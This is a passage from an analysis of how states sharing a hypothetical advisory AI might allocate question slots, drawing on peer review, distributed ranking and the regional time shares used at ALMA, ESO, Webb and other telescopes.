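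Hiding members' names would also not remove differences in how well they write requests. At ALMA, applicants from North America and Europe ranked above average both before and after their names were hidden. Those from Chile, East Asia and most other places ranked below average, though East Asian requests have improved since 2022. The reasons are unclear but could include experience, command of English or better ideas. If requests to the shared advisor followed the same pattern, a member with many trained scientists would win more slots even if reviewers didn't know who had written the request.

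Anonymity also conflicts with judging need. A small country with no epidemiologists may need an answer more than a rich one that asks the same question, but reviewers cannot take this into account if the request has to conceal the asker's circumstances. The owners could adapt Hubble's two steps by having reviewers rank the questions without names and then open a separate statement of those circumstances. But Hubble's second step can only remove a request, whereas a statement of need would have to be able to move one up, which would let politics influence the ranking again.

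### Would another committee choose the same requests?

If merit ranking measured the quality of requests precisely, two good committees would pick nearly the same ones. Patat (2018), in *Peer-Review Under Review*, tested this with eight years of records from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile. The records covered 14,891 requests and more than 142,000 grades from 527 reviewers. Panels of six had graded each request, or each part of it, from 1 (outstanding) to 5. Patat used the grades reviewers gave at home, before discussion could influence them.

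He first compared pairs of reviewers on the same panel. Of the requests that one reviewer put in the top quarter, the other put 34 per cent in the top quarter and about 18 per cent in the bottom quarter. Chance would put 25 per cent in each.

Groups of reviewers agree with each other more than individuals do, because some of their members' errors cancel out. ESO did not give the same requests to two separate panels, so Patat split each panel of six into two groups of three and compared their average grades. The groups shared 43 per cent of their top quarter and 22 per cent of their top tenth, where chance alone would give 10 per cent. He found no sign of a small set of outstanding requests that every panel would put first. This is a problem for a telescope like Webb, which accepts about one request in eleven.

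Patat built a model to estimate how much the top choices of two full panels would overlap. He assumed that each request has a true grade, equal to the average grade from a very large number of reviewers, and that a single reviewer reports this grade plus a random error. The model matched the ESO data best when the typical error was 1.7 times the spread in true grades. Averaging over *n* reviewers divides the error by the square root of *n*, so for a panel of six it falls to 1.7/√6, or about 0.7 times the spread. The model predicts that two such panels would share about 55 per cent of their top quarter. With 20 reviewers each they would share 70 per cent, and with 100 they would share 86 per cent.

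Patat admits that the idea of a true grade is debatable, since a project's value depends on what else astronomers are doing. But his model fits an independent experiment. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 166 papers to two separate committees without telling them which papers they had in common. The second committee accepted 43 per cent of the papers that the first accepted, which is the figure Patat's model predicts for three reviewers per paper.

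Reviewers at Hubble and Webb discuss requests after grading them alone, and discussion might make the rankings more reliable. Carpenter and Corvillón used records from ALMA's former panels to examine how often two reviewers put the same pair of requests in the same order. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. Reviewers agreed on 56 to 57 per cent of pairs before discussion and 63 to 71 per cent afterwards. Even after discussion, a request that one reviewer placed in the top tenth had an 18 per cent chance of being in another's bottom half.

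Reviewers may agree more after discussion without being any closer to what a second panel would decide, because they have all heard the same arguments and one confident member can sway the whole panel. Carpenter and Corvillón point to studies in other fields in which separate panels reached quite different results even though the members of each panel had come to agree.

If there are far more excellent requests than hours, two committees can choose different ones and both end up with an excellent programme. Patat makes a similar point, and it is a good defence of the system for astronomy as a whole. It is less comforting for the applicants who lose, which for a shared advisory AI would be states. A government that lost its slot for a question about its water supply could fairly say that another set of experts might well have chosen that question.

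### What ranking could do for questions

Committees are much better at spotting weak requests. In Patat's model, a request from the true bottom quarter has about a 1 per cent chance of being ranked in a panel's top quarter, and a request from the true top quarter has about the same chance of being ranked in the bottom quarter. Of the invented 14,400 requests, 3,600 would be in the true top quarter. A panel would lose about 36 of these if it discarded its bottom quarter, and about 360 if it discarded its bottom half. These figures assume that reviewers of questions would be as consistent as astronomers, which may be optimistic when the requests are so varied.

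Reviewers could reject questions that are too vague to answer or whose answers nobody could check. Hubble's test of whether a request needs Hubble would carry over well, because an ordinary AI model or a good library could answer many questions almost as well as the shared advisor.

A panel that sees every request in its field can also notice when several are alike. STScI may reject one of two Webb requests that would produce nearly the same science. The owners of the shared advisor could instead merge similar questions that members were willing to show the panel.

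Removing the weak requests would still leave about 3,600 very good ones for 1,200 slots, and a committee could not reliably pick the best third. Increasing the panel from six reviewers to 20 more than triples the work but raises the overlap in the top quarter only from 55 to 70 per cent. The owners might do better to draw lots among requests near the cut-off, as a later section discusses.

More reviewers would not help to choose between one member's vaccine and another's dam, because experts have no authority to decide how much each country's safety should count. The owners would have to decide that themselves, for example by agreeing, before any expert reads a request, on how many slots each member or subject gets.

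## Ranking by the applicants themselves at ALMA

ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, gets about 1,700 requests a year, and by 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels to judge them. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that a typical panel that year had 75 requests to read, and that some earlier panels had as many as 150. In 2021 the observatory gave most of this work to the applicants by adopting distributed peer review, in which each applicant must rank a set of rival requests.

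States that shared an advisor might like having applicants rank each other's requests, because nobody would have to appoint a powerful committee and the number of reviewers would grow with the number of requests. But the reviewers would be judging their own competitors.

### Merrifield and Saari's scheme

Michael Merrifield, an astronomer at the University of Nottingham, once had three weeks to assess 113 requests for ESO, on top of his normal job. He and Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, looked for a way to share out this work. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposes that the observatory send each applicant *m* rival requests from the same field, replacing any that involve a conflict of interest. The applicant ranks them as they think the whole community would, even if they disagree. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own request. The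 observatory combines the lists into one ranking and moves an applicant's own request up a few places if their list closely matches the result.

To combine the lists, Merrifield and Saari adapt the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth-century French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda. The top request in a list of *m* gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. A request therefore gets one point for each rival ranked below it. Since *m* applicants read each request, its total lies between 0 and *m*(*m* − 1), and dividing by *m*(*m* − 1) gives a score between 0 and 1. With *m* = 4, a request that two reviewers put first, one puts second and one puts last gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 8 points out of 12, or 0.67.

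The Borda count favours requests with broad support, and a single dishonest voter can't easily distort it. But it isn't strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that tactical voting can subvert any fair voting system with more than two possible outcomes. Merrifield and Saari therefore added the reward for good reviewing, which depends on a quality score:

*Q* = 1 − *D* / int(*m*²/2).

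Here *D* is the total number of places by which the applicant's ranks differ from the order of the same *m* requests in the combined ranking, and "int" means rounding down to a whole number. With *m* = 4, the divisor is 8. If the combined ranking is W, X, Y, Z, an applicant who swaps the top two has W and X wrong by one place each, so *D* = 2 and *Q* = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An applicant who reverses the list is wrong by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, so *D* = 8 and *Q* = 0.

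Merrifield and Saari suggest moving applicants up if they score above 0.6 and down if they score below 0.3, by at most ten places in a list of 100. They think reviewers can't reliably separate requests that close together anyway. The cut-offs would deter laziness only moderately, since someone who ranked four requests at random would score below 0.3 a little over half the time and above 0.6 one time in six.

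They tested the scheme in a simulation of 100 requests with a known true order. Honest reviewers could not tell apart requests within ten places of each other but otherwise ranked them correctly. Even when each reviewer saw only two requests, the combined ranking picked out the best ones reasonably well. When each saw eight, the errors in the combined ranking were about as small as the reviewers' own uncertainty. In a harsher version, 85 per cent of reviewers were competent, 10 per cent ranked at random and 5 per cent maliciously reversed their lists. *Q* separated the three groups fairly well, and the ranking improved when they excluded the reviewers who scored worst.

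The scheme's inventors admit that it has weaknesses. Applicants who want to match the consensus may be afraid to support an unusual idea. And since reviewers never meet, a reviewer who knows that the proposed work has already been done can't warn the others. Merrifield and Saari suggest that experts could check the winning requests for such problems.

### What ALMA adopted

ALMA kept the compulsory reviewing but left out the reward. According to ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*, the 2026 rules apply to all requests for less than 50 hours on the main array. Each team names one of its members as a reviewer. Software picks ten requests that suit the reviewer's expertise, and the reviewer ranks them from 1 (strongest) to 10 and comments on each. Every request gets ten reviews. ALMA disqualifies the request that a reviewer represents if the reviewer misses the deadline, and may do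 so if the reviewer acts in bad faith.

The threat seems to work. In the first full round, in 2021, reviewers completed 1,492 of 1,497 sets on time. ALMA gave the reviewers of the other five a short grace period and rejected only one request because of missing reviews.

Reviewers can then read the anonymous comments of the other nine people who assessed the same request, and revise their own ranks. Carpenter and Corvillón found that reviewers changed only 6.5 per cent of ranks, mostly by one place. Finally, ALMA discards the worst rank each request received and averages the other nine. Apart from the discarded rank, this is equivalent to a Borda count in which a rank of *r* in a set of ten is worth 10 − *r* points.

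In 2021 ALMA still counted all ten ranks each request received. Donovan Meyer and colleagues tested the effect of dropping the best and worst ranks. Most requests would have moved only slightly, but eight would have moved more than 100 places. The current rule protects a request from one hostile or careless reviewer but does nothing about a reviewer who is too generous.

ALMA also asks reviewers to give their own view of each request's scientific priority rather than predict the other reviewers' views. Donovan Meyer and colleagues object that Merrifield and Saari's reward could penalise people for honest differences of opinion. For example, a specialist who correctly identified a fatal flaw that every other reviewer missed would get a low *Q*.

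### Comparing applicants with panels

Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight rounds of panel review with five rounds of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 requests and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. The overall patterns hardly changed. Under both systems, requests from men and women ranked about equally well, and the top 15 per cent of requests covered about 87 per cent of ALMA's subject keywords. Most regional differences also persisted.

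The main exception is the most experienced applicants, who lost much of their advantage, though ALMA says in its own summary of the results that the advantage is gone. Anonymity is the more likely cause, but ALMA introduced dual-anonymous review and distributed review in the same year, so the study can't separate their effects.

Individual reviewers disagree a great deal. About 26 per cent of requests were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Panels were little better. Carpenter and Corvillón found almost the same spread of ranks when they simulated this system using the scores panel members gave before meeting. With scores from after the meeting, the share of requests ranked both first and last fell to 17 per cent. When two applicants ranked the same pair of requests, they agreed on the order little more than half the time, as did two panel members before discussion.

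These figures also cast doubt on the 2009 simulation. If reviewers could tell apart any two requests more than ten places apart in a list of 100, two of them would agree on about 90 per cent of pairs, but real reviewers agree on barely more than half. An honest applicant's *Q* would therefore often look much like that of someone who ranked at random. A reward based on it would depend heavily on luck, so ALMA probably lost little by leaving the reward out.

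ESO ran a more direct comparison in 2018, described in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020). In it, 172 volunteers reviewed one another's requests while ESO's usual panels assessed the same ones. Two groups of three applicants shared about 40 per cent of their top quarter, much like two groups of three panel members. The volunteers' rankings had no effect on who got telescope time, so the experiment shows only that applicants can judge about as consistently as panels when they have no reason to cheat.

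Distributed review spares a few people from reading 75 or more requests, but everyone who applies has to read ten, every year they apply. Some resent the work or rush it. In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate comments written by others, without showing who wrote them or what rank went with them. They rated 54 per cent as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as poor. Students' comments were rated about as highly as those of senior researchers. Each team gets ten reviews, so it has about a 65 per cent chance of receiving at least one poor one.

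### Marking down rivals

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested in a laboratory how people review their competitors. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 people made artworks and reviewed one another's. Competition led to more varied work, but more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reports that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more work, but the art they accepted was no better.

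Those participants scored each work. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that the best way to cheat under scoring is to give every rival the lowest score. Ranking makes this impossible because someone has to come first, so a cheat has to choose which rivals to rank low.

To see how people would manipulate rankings, Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students play a ranking game and told them to cheat. Each player had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four others, whose values they could see. An honest player would put the highest value first. In the first round, about half the players reversed the order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 per cent of those whose tactics the researchers could identify had found a better method, which was to put the players closest to their own value last and those furthest from it first.

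For example, a player with a value of 10 might have to rank players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. A cheat might submit 2, 16, 7, 12, which puts the 12 last and gives first place to a player who is no threat. If the combined ranking was correct, Merrifield and Saari's score, *Q*, would be 0.25, low enough for a penalty. But a more careful cheat could keep the true order and move only the 12 to the bottom, which would raise *Q* to 0.5, too high for a penalty.

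At ALMA, this kind of cheating would rarely help much. A reviewer can change the scores of only ten requests, so in a field of 300, the reviewer's own request can climb at most ten places. Each of the ten also has nine other reviews. Still, a few places can matter to an applicant near the cut-off.

Stelmakh and colleagues also designed a statistical test to detect cheating. For each reviewer, they compare the final rank of the reviewer's own request with the average rank it would have received if the reviewer had ranked the others at random. They then repeat the calculation many times, each time shuffling the record of who wrote which request. If reviewers' rankings help their own requests much more than they help requests matched to them by chance, some of the reviewers are probably cheating.

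The test works well only when it also has honest rankings of the same players. With these, it detected cheating in 57 to 100 per cent of trials in the first four rounds, but without them the rate was 1 to 17 per cent, even though nearly every player was cheating. In a fifth round, in which students competed against each other instead of against honest computer players, both versions detected cheating less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed this to an unlucky choice of who ranked whom. The test also evaluates all reviewers together, so it can't identify which of them cheated.

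Carpenter and Corvillón did not test for dishonest ranking at ALMA. Applicants agreed at least as often as panel members did, and widespread cheating would probably have made them agree less often. This is weak evidence against cheating, because it would not reveal a few cheats.

### Partitioning

Organisers can also remove the incentive to cheat. They split the applicants into two groups, have each group review only the other's requests, and choose the winners in each group separately, so nobody reviews a request that competes with their own. The method is strategy-proof as long as reviewers care only about whether their own request succeeds.

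The drawback is that the best reviewer for a request may be in the same group as its author. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss using 883 papers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and a score for how well each reviewer's expertise fitted each paper. Splitting the authors into groups at random reduced the total fit by nearly 20 per cent. An algorithm that tried to put authors and their best reviewers in different groups reduced it by less than 1 per cent when each paper had one reviewer.

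Organisers can avoid the loss altogether by making more groups. If each request gets *k* reviews, 2*k* + 1 groups are always enough to keep every reviewer with the requests they know best. With ALMA's ten reviews per request, that means 21 groups of about 76 requests each. But each group would need its own quota, and a good request could fail because it was in a strong group.

ALMA does not partition its applicants. It matches reviewers to requests by expertise, so reviewers often judge work close to their own. This helps accuracy but gives them more reason to cheat.

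### Five members instead of a thousand reviewers

About 1,000 people review requests for ALMA each year. Suppose that five states owned the hypothetical shared advisor and each government ranked the others' requests. If each state sent a fifth of the running example's 14,400 requests a year, each government would judge 11,520 requests from rivals. A government that cheated could give unfairly low ranks to hundreds of rival requests, far more than the few that a cheating astronomer can affect.

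Averaging would also give less protection against hostile reviewers than it does at ALMA. If every honest reviewer ranked a request second in a set of ten, one hostile reviewer who ranked it last would do no damage at ALMA, which discards the worst rank. Two such reviewers would worsen its average rank from 2 to 2.9. A request to the shared advisor would have only four reviewers, one for each of the other members. Discarding the worst rank would still remove the effect of one hostile government, but two would worsen the average to 4.7, close to the 5.5 of a typical request.

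Hostile pairs of reviewers would also be harder to avoid among five governments. If 5 per cent of ALMA's reviewers were malicious, as in the 2009 simulation, about 9 per cent of requests would go to two or more of them. If two of the five governments were hostile, both would review every request from the other three.

As the previous section explained, reviewers could often guess which of five members had asked a question. The asker could also guess who had ranked its question last, since only four other members would rank it, and might retaliate. Two governments might also agree to rank each other's questions first. ALMA's rule discards only the worst rank, so it would not stop such a deal.

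Merrifield and Saari's reward could make matters worse. If three allied governments ranked requests the same way, they would largely determine the combined ranking. They would earn high scores for agreeing with it, while honest members that disagreed would lose places.

With five members, partitioning would produce groups of two and three, so only two or three governments could review each request. If the government with the best dam engineers was in the asker's group, it could not review the request. Partitioning also assumes that reviewers care only about their own requests. A government might want its neighbour's question about gas prices to fail even without gaining another slot itself.

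The owners could go further and put each member in its own group, with a fixed number of slots. No member could then win more slots by ranking others' questions dishonestly. But this would be a system of fixed member shares, and the reviewers would only be choosing among each member's own questions, which the member could do itself.

### A pool of individual scientists

The owners could follow ALMA more closely by having applicants name, for each request, a scientist who would rank ten other requests in the same field. At 40 minutes per request, this would take each scientist just under seven hours. The total would be 96,000 hours a year, twice the total for the committees in the previous section, but thousands of people would share the work.

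If the scientists judged independently, this would restore most of the benefit of averaging. Each request would have ten reviewers who knew the subject, so one person's mistake or grudge would have little effect.

But averaging doesn't remove a bias that many reviewers share. Suppose a strong member supplied 40 per cent of the pool and told its scientists to rank a rival's requests last. On average, four of the ten reviewers of each such request would be hostile. A request that deserved second place would then have an average rank of 4.7, even after the operator discarded the worst rank. Two hostile governments could do the same damage when only four governments reviewed each request.

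The owners could limit this by allowing at most two reviewers from each member per request and none from the member that asked. Each request would then have eight reviews. If the operator discarded the two best and the two worst ranks, no member acting alone could do much to lower the ranking of a rival's question or raise that of a friend's, though two members working together still could.

In a large pool, the reviewers would be harder to identify than the askers. A government that lost would struggle to work out which of thousands of scientists had ranked its request last. The greater danger would be that a scientist's own government might demand to see the rankings before they were submitted. ALMA's second stage suggests a partial defence. If scientists could privately revise their ranks later, a government could not be sure it had seen the final list.

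Who chose the scientists would also matter. ALMA lets each team pick its own reviewer, but a ministry would be tempted to pick someone loyal. The owners could instead choose scientists by lot from lists compiled by universities and scientific academies, including some outside the member states. Scientists chosen this way would have no request of their own to promote. The owners would probably have to pay them, though, because ALMA penalizes reviewers who don't review by rejecting their own proposals, and that penalty would not work on these scientists.

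A larger pool of scientists would do little to improve partitioning, because the competitors would still be five states. Keeping scientists from ranking requests that compete with their own country's would still require dividing the scientists by nationality, into the same groups of two and three states.

More people would also see the requests. In ESO's experiment, 167 people had access to requests, compared with 78 under the panel system, and Kerzendorf and colleagues list the risk to confidentiality as one of the main drawbacks. Like a committee, the pool would suit only questions that members were willing to show one another. It would work best where a government would gain little from blocking a rival's request.

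## Shares fixed by membership and contribution

If each owner of the shared advisor had a fixed number of question slots, a rival could not take any of them by ranking its own requests dishonestly. Even the smallest owner would be sure of some answers. But an owner that had used up its share could have a good question turned down while another owner's weaker question was accepted. ALMA gives some idea of how large this drawback would be, because it ranks nearly all requests together and applies its partners' shares afterwards.

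### From one ranking to a queue

Europe and North America each have 33.75 per cent of ALMA's observing time, East Asia has 22.5 per cent and Chile has 10 per cent. Carpenter (2020), in *Principles of the ALMA Proposal Review Process*, explains that Chile receives its share as the host country. The other three divide the remaining 90 per cent in proportion to their contributions, with 37.5 per cent of it going to Europe, 37.5 per cent to North America and 25 per cent to East Asia. The rules set no separate shares for countries within a region, so Spanish and Danish astronomers compete for the same European hours.

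Once the reviewers have ranked the requests, staff build the observing queue. According to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Cycle 12 Proposal Review* (2025), they work mainly from the ranking but keep each region's hours close to its share. Grade A requests take up to a third of the time, and ALMA carries them over to the next year if it cannot finish them. Grade B requests fill the rest. Grade C requests are backups for when the weather or the arrangement of the antennas does not suit any higher-graded request. Staff balance the regions within Grade A and Grade B separately so that no region gets its share mostly in lower-priority time. The director then sends the list to the observatory's Director's Council and a representative of Chile for agreement.

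Fixed shares can change which requests get telescope time. Suppose a telescope has 50 hours to award, and its two members, A and B, have shares of 60 and 40 per cent. Together they submit ten requests of 10 hours each. A's requests take the top five places in the ranking, and B's best two rank sixth and eighth. On rank alone, A would get all 50 hours. With shares, A gets 30 hours, enough for its best three requests, and B gets 20 hours, enough for its best two. A's fourth and fifth requests fail, although both ranked above everything from B.

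The average rank of the winners goes from 3 to 4. That may be a small loss, since reviewers disagree so much that another group might easily have ranked the sixth request above the fourth. The loss would be much larger if B's best requests had come 40th and 50th in a longer list.

ALMA staff may choose a lower-ranked request over a higher-ranked one because of shares, or because it can run in poor weather, uses an antenna arrangement that few teams want, or targets a part of the sky that few others have asked to observe.

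### Teams from several regions, or from none

ALMA deducts the hours of a request from regions' shares in proportion to the number of leaders from each region. The leaders are the principal investigator and, for some types of request, any co-leaders the team names. Ordinary team members don't count. If a 40-hour request has a European principal investigator and three co-leaders, from Europe, East Asia and Chile, 20 hours come from Europe's share and 10 each from East Asia's and Chile's. A leader who has access through more than one region, for example because of a joint appointment, chooses which region to count under.

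If the only leader of a request comes from outside all four regions, the time comes out of every region's allocation in proportion to its share. A 20-hour request then takes 6.75 hours each from Europe and North America, 4.5 from East Asia and 2 from Chile. If outsiders' requests take up more than 5 per cent of ALMA's time, the excess comes out of North America's allocation, in line with US government policy.

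This rule is simple enough for anyone to check, but it gives a team a reason to choose its leader from the region with the least competition. A later section discusses this problem under the term "proxy members".

### How much the shares change

In Cycle 12, in 2025, teams requested seven hours on ALMA's main array for each hour available. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) reports that they requested 8.7 hours for each hour available the following year. In both years, the ratio differed widely between regions.

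| Region | Share of time | Hours requested, 2025 | High-priority hours won, 2025 | Oversubscription, 2025 | Oversubscription, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33.75% | 11,248 | 1,363 | 7.8:1 | 10.2:1 |
| North America | 33.75% | 9,510 | 1,378 | 6.6:1 | 7.7:1 |
| East Asia | 22.5% | 6,094 | 910 | 6.3:1 | 8.1:1 |
| Chile | 10% | 2,454 | 462 | 5.7:1 | 5.2:1 |
| Outsiders | none | 757 | 45 | – | – |

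In 2025, Chilean-led teams won 19 per cent of the hours they requested, and European-led teams won 12 per cent. Yet Carpenter and Corvillón found that, under both of ALMA's review systems, requests from Chile and East Asia ranked below average, while requests from Europe and North America ranked above average. Without shares, Chile and East Asia would probably have won less time.

The results for outsiders hint at how much less. Their requests also tend to rank below average, but they have no share, and they won only 6 per cent of the hours they requested. This evidence is weak because only two of their requests succeeded.

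European teams accounted for 38 per cent of the hours that the four regions requested. If every region's requests had been equally good, Europe would have won about 38 per cent of the time on rank alone, so by this rough calculation the shares moved 4 to 5 per cent of the time to other regions. The true figure is probably higher, because European and North American requests rank above average.

These gaps between regions can change. *Current Metrics of EA Proposals* (Hatsukade, 2026) shows that East Asia has been catching up with Europe since ALMA introduced review by applicants in 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that East Asian astronomers may have learned what a strong request looks like by reviewing ten rivals' requests every year. The improvement began a year after the new system did, which fits this explanation. But Chilean astronomers also review rivals' requests, and their own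 have not improved in the same way.

Europe does not seem to have benefited from having the most reviewers. ALMA used to choose panel members roughly in proportion to the regional shares. Under the present system, Europeans have made up 37 to 41 per cent of reviewers and Chileans only 3 to 6 per cent, yet European requests rank, if anything, slightly worse than they did under the panels.

ALMA does not enforce the shares on its two smaller sets of antennas. In 2025 North America won 44 per cent of the high-priority hours on one of them, the 7-metre array, and Europe won 21 per cent, though the two had requested similar amounts. The gap almost disappears once Grade C requests are included, so a few big projects may explain it. Even if the gap was only bad luck, a region that had paid for a third of the observatory might be unhappy with 21 per cent.

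### When observed time drifts from the shares

A region may not receive all the hours that ALMA awards it, because bad weather and breakdowns affect some projects more than others. ALMA lost more than 200 hours to power cuts in Cycle 11. Staff therefore record how much time each region has received and try to match the shares over two years rather than one. If gaps appear in the queue, the director can add requests that were not selected at first, taking into account their rank and the regional shares.

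Small imbalances have still built up over the years, according to the *ASAC Fall 2025 Report* (Milam, 2025), written for ALMA's scientific advisory committee. The committee welcomed measures to correct them. It also asked ALMA to track how much of each region's time goes to completed projects, since a region could receive all its hours and still have many unfinished projects.

A region can also get its full share without leading the biggest projects. Only three of ALMA's Large Programs have had an East Asian principal investigator, and ALMA has approved none led from the region since Cycle 8, in 2021.

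The owners of a shared advisor would have similar problems if they counted only slots awarded. One member's answers might come back in a week, while another's might wait three months for a checker with the right expertise. The owners could track how many checked answers each member received and how long each answer took.

### Minimum shares on Hubble and Webb

Europe and Canada each get a minimum share of Webb's observing time, averaged over the telescope's life. The European Space Agency (ESA) provided one of the telescope's instruments, half of another, the launch and 15 scientists to support operations. In return, according to ESA's *Europe's role in Webb*, astronomers in its member states get at least 15 per cent of the time, the same terms as on Hubble. Canada gets at least 5 per cent. STScI reviews requests without regard to nationality and reports that its normal selection process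 is meeting both minimums.

Europe has stayed well above its minimum share. Its teams won 30 per cent of the time in Webb's first cycle, according to ESA's *Announcement Archive*, and 2,125 of 8,009 hours, or 26.5 per cent, in Cycle 5. Canada is much closer to its minimum. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that Canadian teams won 445 hours in Cycle 5, or 5.6 per cent, from nine observing requests. If one average-sized request had failed, Canada would have fallen just below its 5 per cent minimum. One such year would not break the agreement, but several might force STScI to find extra time for Canada.

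A guaranteed minimum displaces no requests as long as every member reaches it on merit. When it does displace requests, it usually displaces fewer than a fixed share like ALMA's. Suppose that in the earlier example B had a guaranteed minimum of 20 per cent instead of a share of 40 per cent. B's best request, ranked sixth, would replace A's fifth, so A would lose one request instead of two.

But A would then have 80 per cent of the time. Astronomers may not mind if one country makes most of the discoveries, because everyone can read about them. States would probably mind if one member received most of the advisor's answers, especially the confidential ones. Fixed shares protect the weakest member and also limit the strongest, and for a shared advisor, limiting the strongest could matter more.

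### A single list or separate national committees

ESO also belongs to many countries, but it allocates time on its own telescopes by working down a single ranked list until the time runs out. *End-to-end science operations in the era of extremely large telescopes* (Hainaut, Lemoine-Busserolle and colleagues, 2022) describes constraints such as moonlight, weather and the observatory's operating policies, but mentions no national quotas. ESO does monitor its reviewers' nationalities to keep the committees balanced. Under such a system, a country could help pay for the telescopes but win little time on them.

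At Gemini, a pair of telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, each partner ranks its own astronomers' requests, and an international committee merges the lists. The planned Thirty Meter Telescope would work similarly. Each partner would choose its own reviewers and criteria, then submit a ranked list with the hours it had awarded to each request. A committee with members from every partner would combine the lists. The partners in Las Cumbres Observatory, a network of robotic telescopes, also use their own procedures to divide their shares of observing time, according to the observatory's *Network Time Allocation Process*.

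With separate committees, each partner can follow its own priorities. In the earlier example, B might prefer its tenth-ranked request to its eighth because the tenth would train more students. Under ALMA's system, B cannot make that choice because the common ranking determines which of its requests succeed.

Separate committees make joint projects harder, though. A team from several countries may have to request part of its time from each partner, and one refusal can leave it with too few hours to finish. Two partners might also approve nearly identical projects unless the merging committee notices.

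The Giant Magellan Telescope, which is also not yet operating, may offer a compromise in which each partner would decide how much of its time to put into a common competition and how much to award on its own. This would suit a shared advisor well, because each member could choose how many slots to keep for questions it wanted to hide and would have to trust outside experts only with the rest.

Partners with equal hours may not get equally useful time, because an hour under a clear sky is worth more than an hour under thin cloud. Hainaut and colleagues write that the Thirty Meter Telescope's scheduling software is meant to share out observing conditions, good and bad, as well as completed projects among the partners. ALMA similarly spreads each region's time across the seasons.

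### Rewards for builders and hosts

Some people get telescope time without competing for it. NASA's *Policy 9* guaranteed about 4,000 hours on Webb to the scientists who built its instruments or advised on the mission, including 900 hours each for the teams behind its main camera and main spectrograph. They had to use these hours in the first thirty months of normal operation. This time could take up at most 49 per cent of the first cycle, 33 per cent of the second and 10 per cent of the third.

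ESO introduced a similar reward for ALMA in 2021, described in *Introducing the new Policy for Guaranteed Time Observations on ALMA*. European institutes that help improve the observatory can earn guaranteed time, which comes out of Europe's share. ALMA's *Cycle 13 Proposer’s Guide* puts the total for that cycle at no more than 24 hours, less than 2 per cent of Europe's time on the main array.

*ASAC March 2026 Report* (Sagawa, 2026) says that East Asian users were still surprised when ESO invited requests for these guaranteed hours. ALMA can carry unfinished guaranteed projects forward for up to five years, and the users wanted to know whether other astronomers could observe the same targets in the meantime. Europe pays for the hours, but astronomers elsewhere could lose the chance to study an object if ALMA reserved it for a European institute.

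The share of ALMA hours that Chile receives as host has no such time limit, and it has stayed about half as oversubscribed as Europe's. In Cycle 9, in 2022, the oversubscription ratios were 3.7:1 for Chile and 7.6:1 for Europe, according to Allegro, the Dutch support centre for ALMA users. Four years later they were 5.2:1 and 10.2:1.

A country that hosted the shared advisor might also ask for extra slots in return for land, electricity and security. Before construction, the other owners could refuse and go elsewhere, because many more countries could host a data centre than have a site as high and dry as ALMA's. But once the advisor was running, the host could threaten to cut off the power. The owners would therefore be safer settling the host's share before they built anything, and perhaps keeping a second copy of the advisor in another country.

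The owners would need to be more cautious about rewarding builders than observatories are in astronomy. If they copied Webb's limits, the state that developed the advisor could have up to 1,960 of the 4,000 slots in the running example in the first year, 1,320 in the second and 400 in the third. The first year's answers might be the most valuable, and the builder could use them to develop a better advisor of its own. A smaller reward spread over ten years would be safer for the other members.

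### Access for non-members

Anyone in the world may request time on ALMA. Astronomers from outside its member regions requested 757 hours in 2025 and won 45, about 1 per cent of the time awarded. This was far below the 5 per cent threshold above which the extra time would count against North America's share. In 2026 their requests doubled to 1,523 hours. Webb is also open to all nationalities. NRAO, the US radio observatory that runs North America's part of ALMA, has long justified open access by arguing that science benefits when telescopes make the best observations, whoever proposes them.

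The owners of a shared advisor could adopt ALMA's charging rule for outsiders. If they reserved up to 5 per cent of 4,000 slots for non-members, a member with a 10 per cent share would give up at most 20 slots a year. This small loss would be worth accepting to let a poor country ask about an epidemic, particularly as the epidemic might spread to the members. The owners could require answers given to outsiders to be made public, so that no member could get extra confidential answers through a friendly non-member.

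Politics can limit open access without ending it. US law restricts NASA's dealings with China. Webb's organisers clarified in August 2026 that, under these restrictions, teams based only in China, or only in China and the United States, can still have their requests reviewed and win telescope time but cannot receive funding, according to Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*.

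The rule mostly affects Americans. STScI's *JWST Grant Funding and Budget Submissions* states that only US investigators can receive its grants, so a team based entirely in China would get no grant anyway. An American who works only with Chinese colleagues can win telescope time but no grant to analyse the results. As worded, the rule does not cover a team that also includes a Canadian.

A shared advisor's owners could likewise let a rival state ask questions if it paid for the computing and checking. That would work for a question about earthquakes, but the owners would be less willing to answer one about semiconductors, whatever the rival paid.

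### Dividing questions by share

Suppose five states contribute 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the advisor's costs. If they divide the 2,800 slots reserved for members in the running example in the same proportions, the smallest contributor gets 140. Under open competition, it would get about 70 if it submitted 5 per cent of the requests and succeeded half as often as average. Fixed shares would protect it from losing slots to members with more scientists and better-written requests, much as they seem to protect Chile at ALMA.

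Fixed shares may also do less harm to the quality of accepted questions than it appears. Experts could not reliably rank a question about a vaccine against one about a dam, so a share that let one in ahead of the other might not displace a better question.

Under ALMA's charging rule, two members that asked a question together would each use half a slot, and both could have the whole answer. Members planning similar questions would therefore have a reason to find each other and ask jointly.

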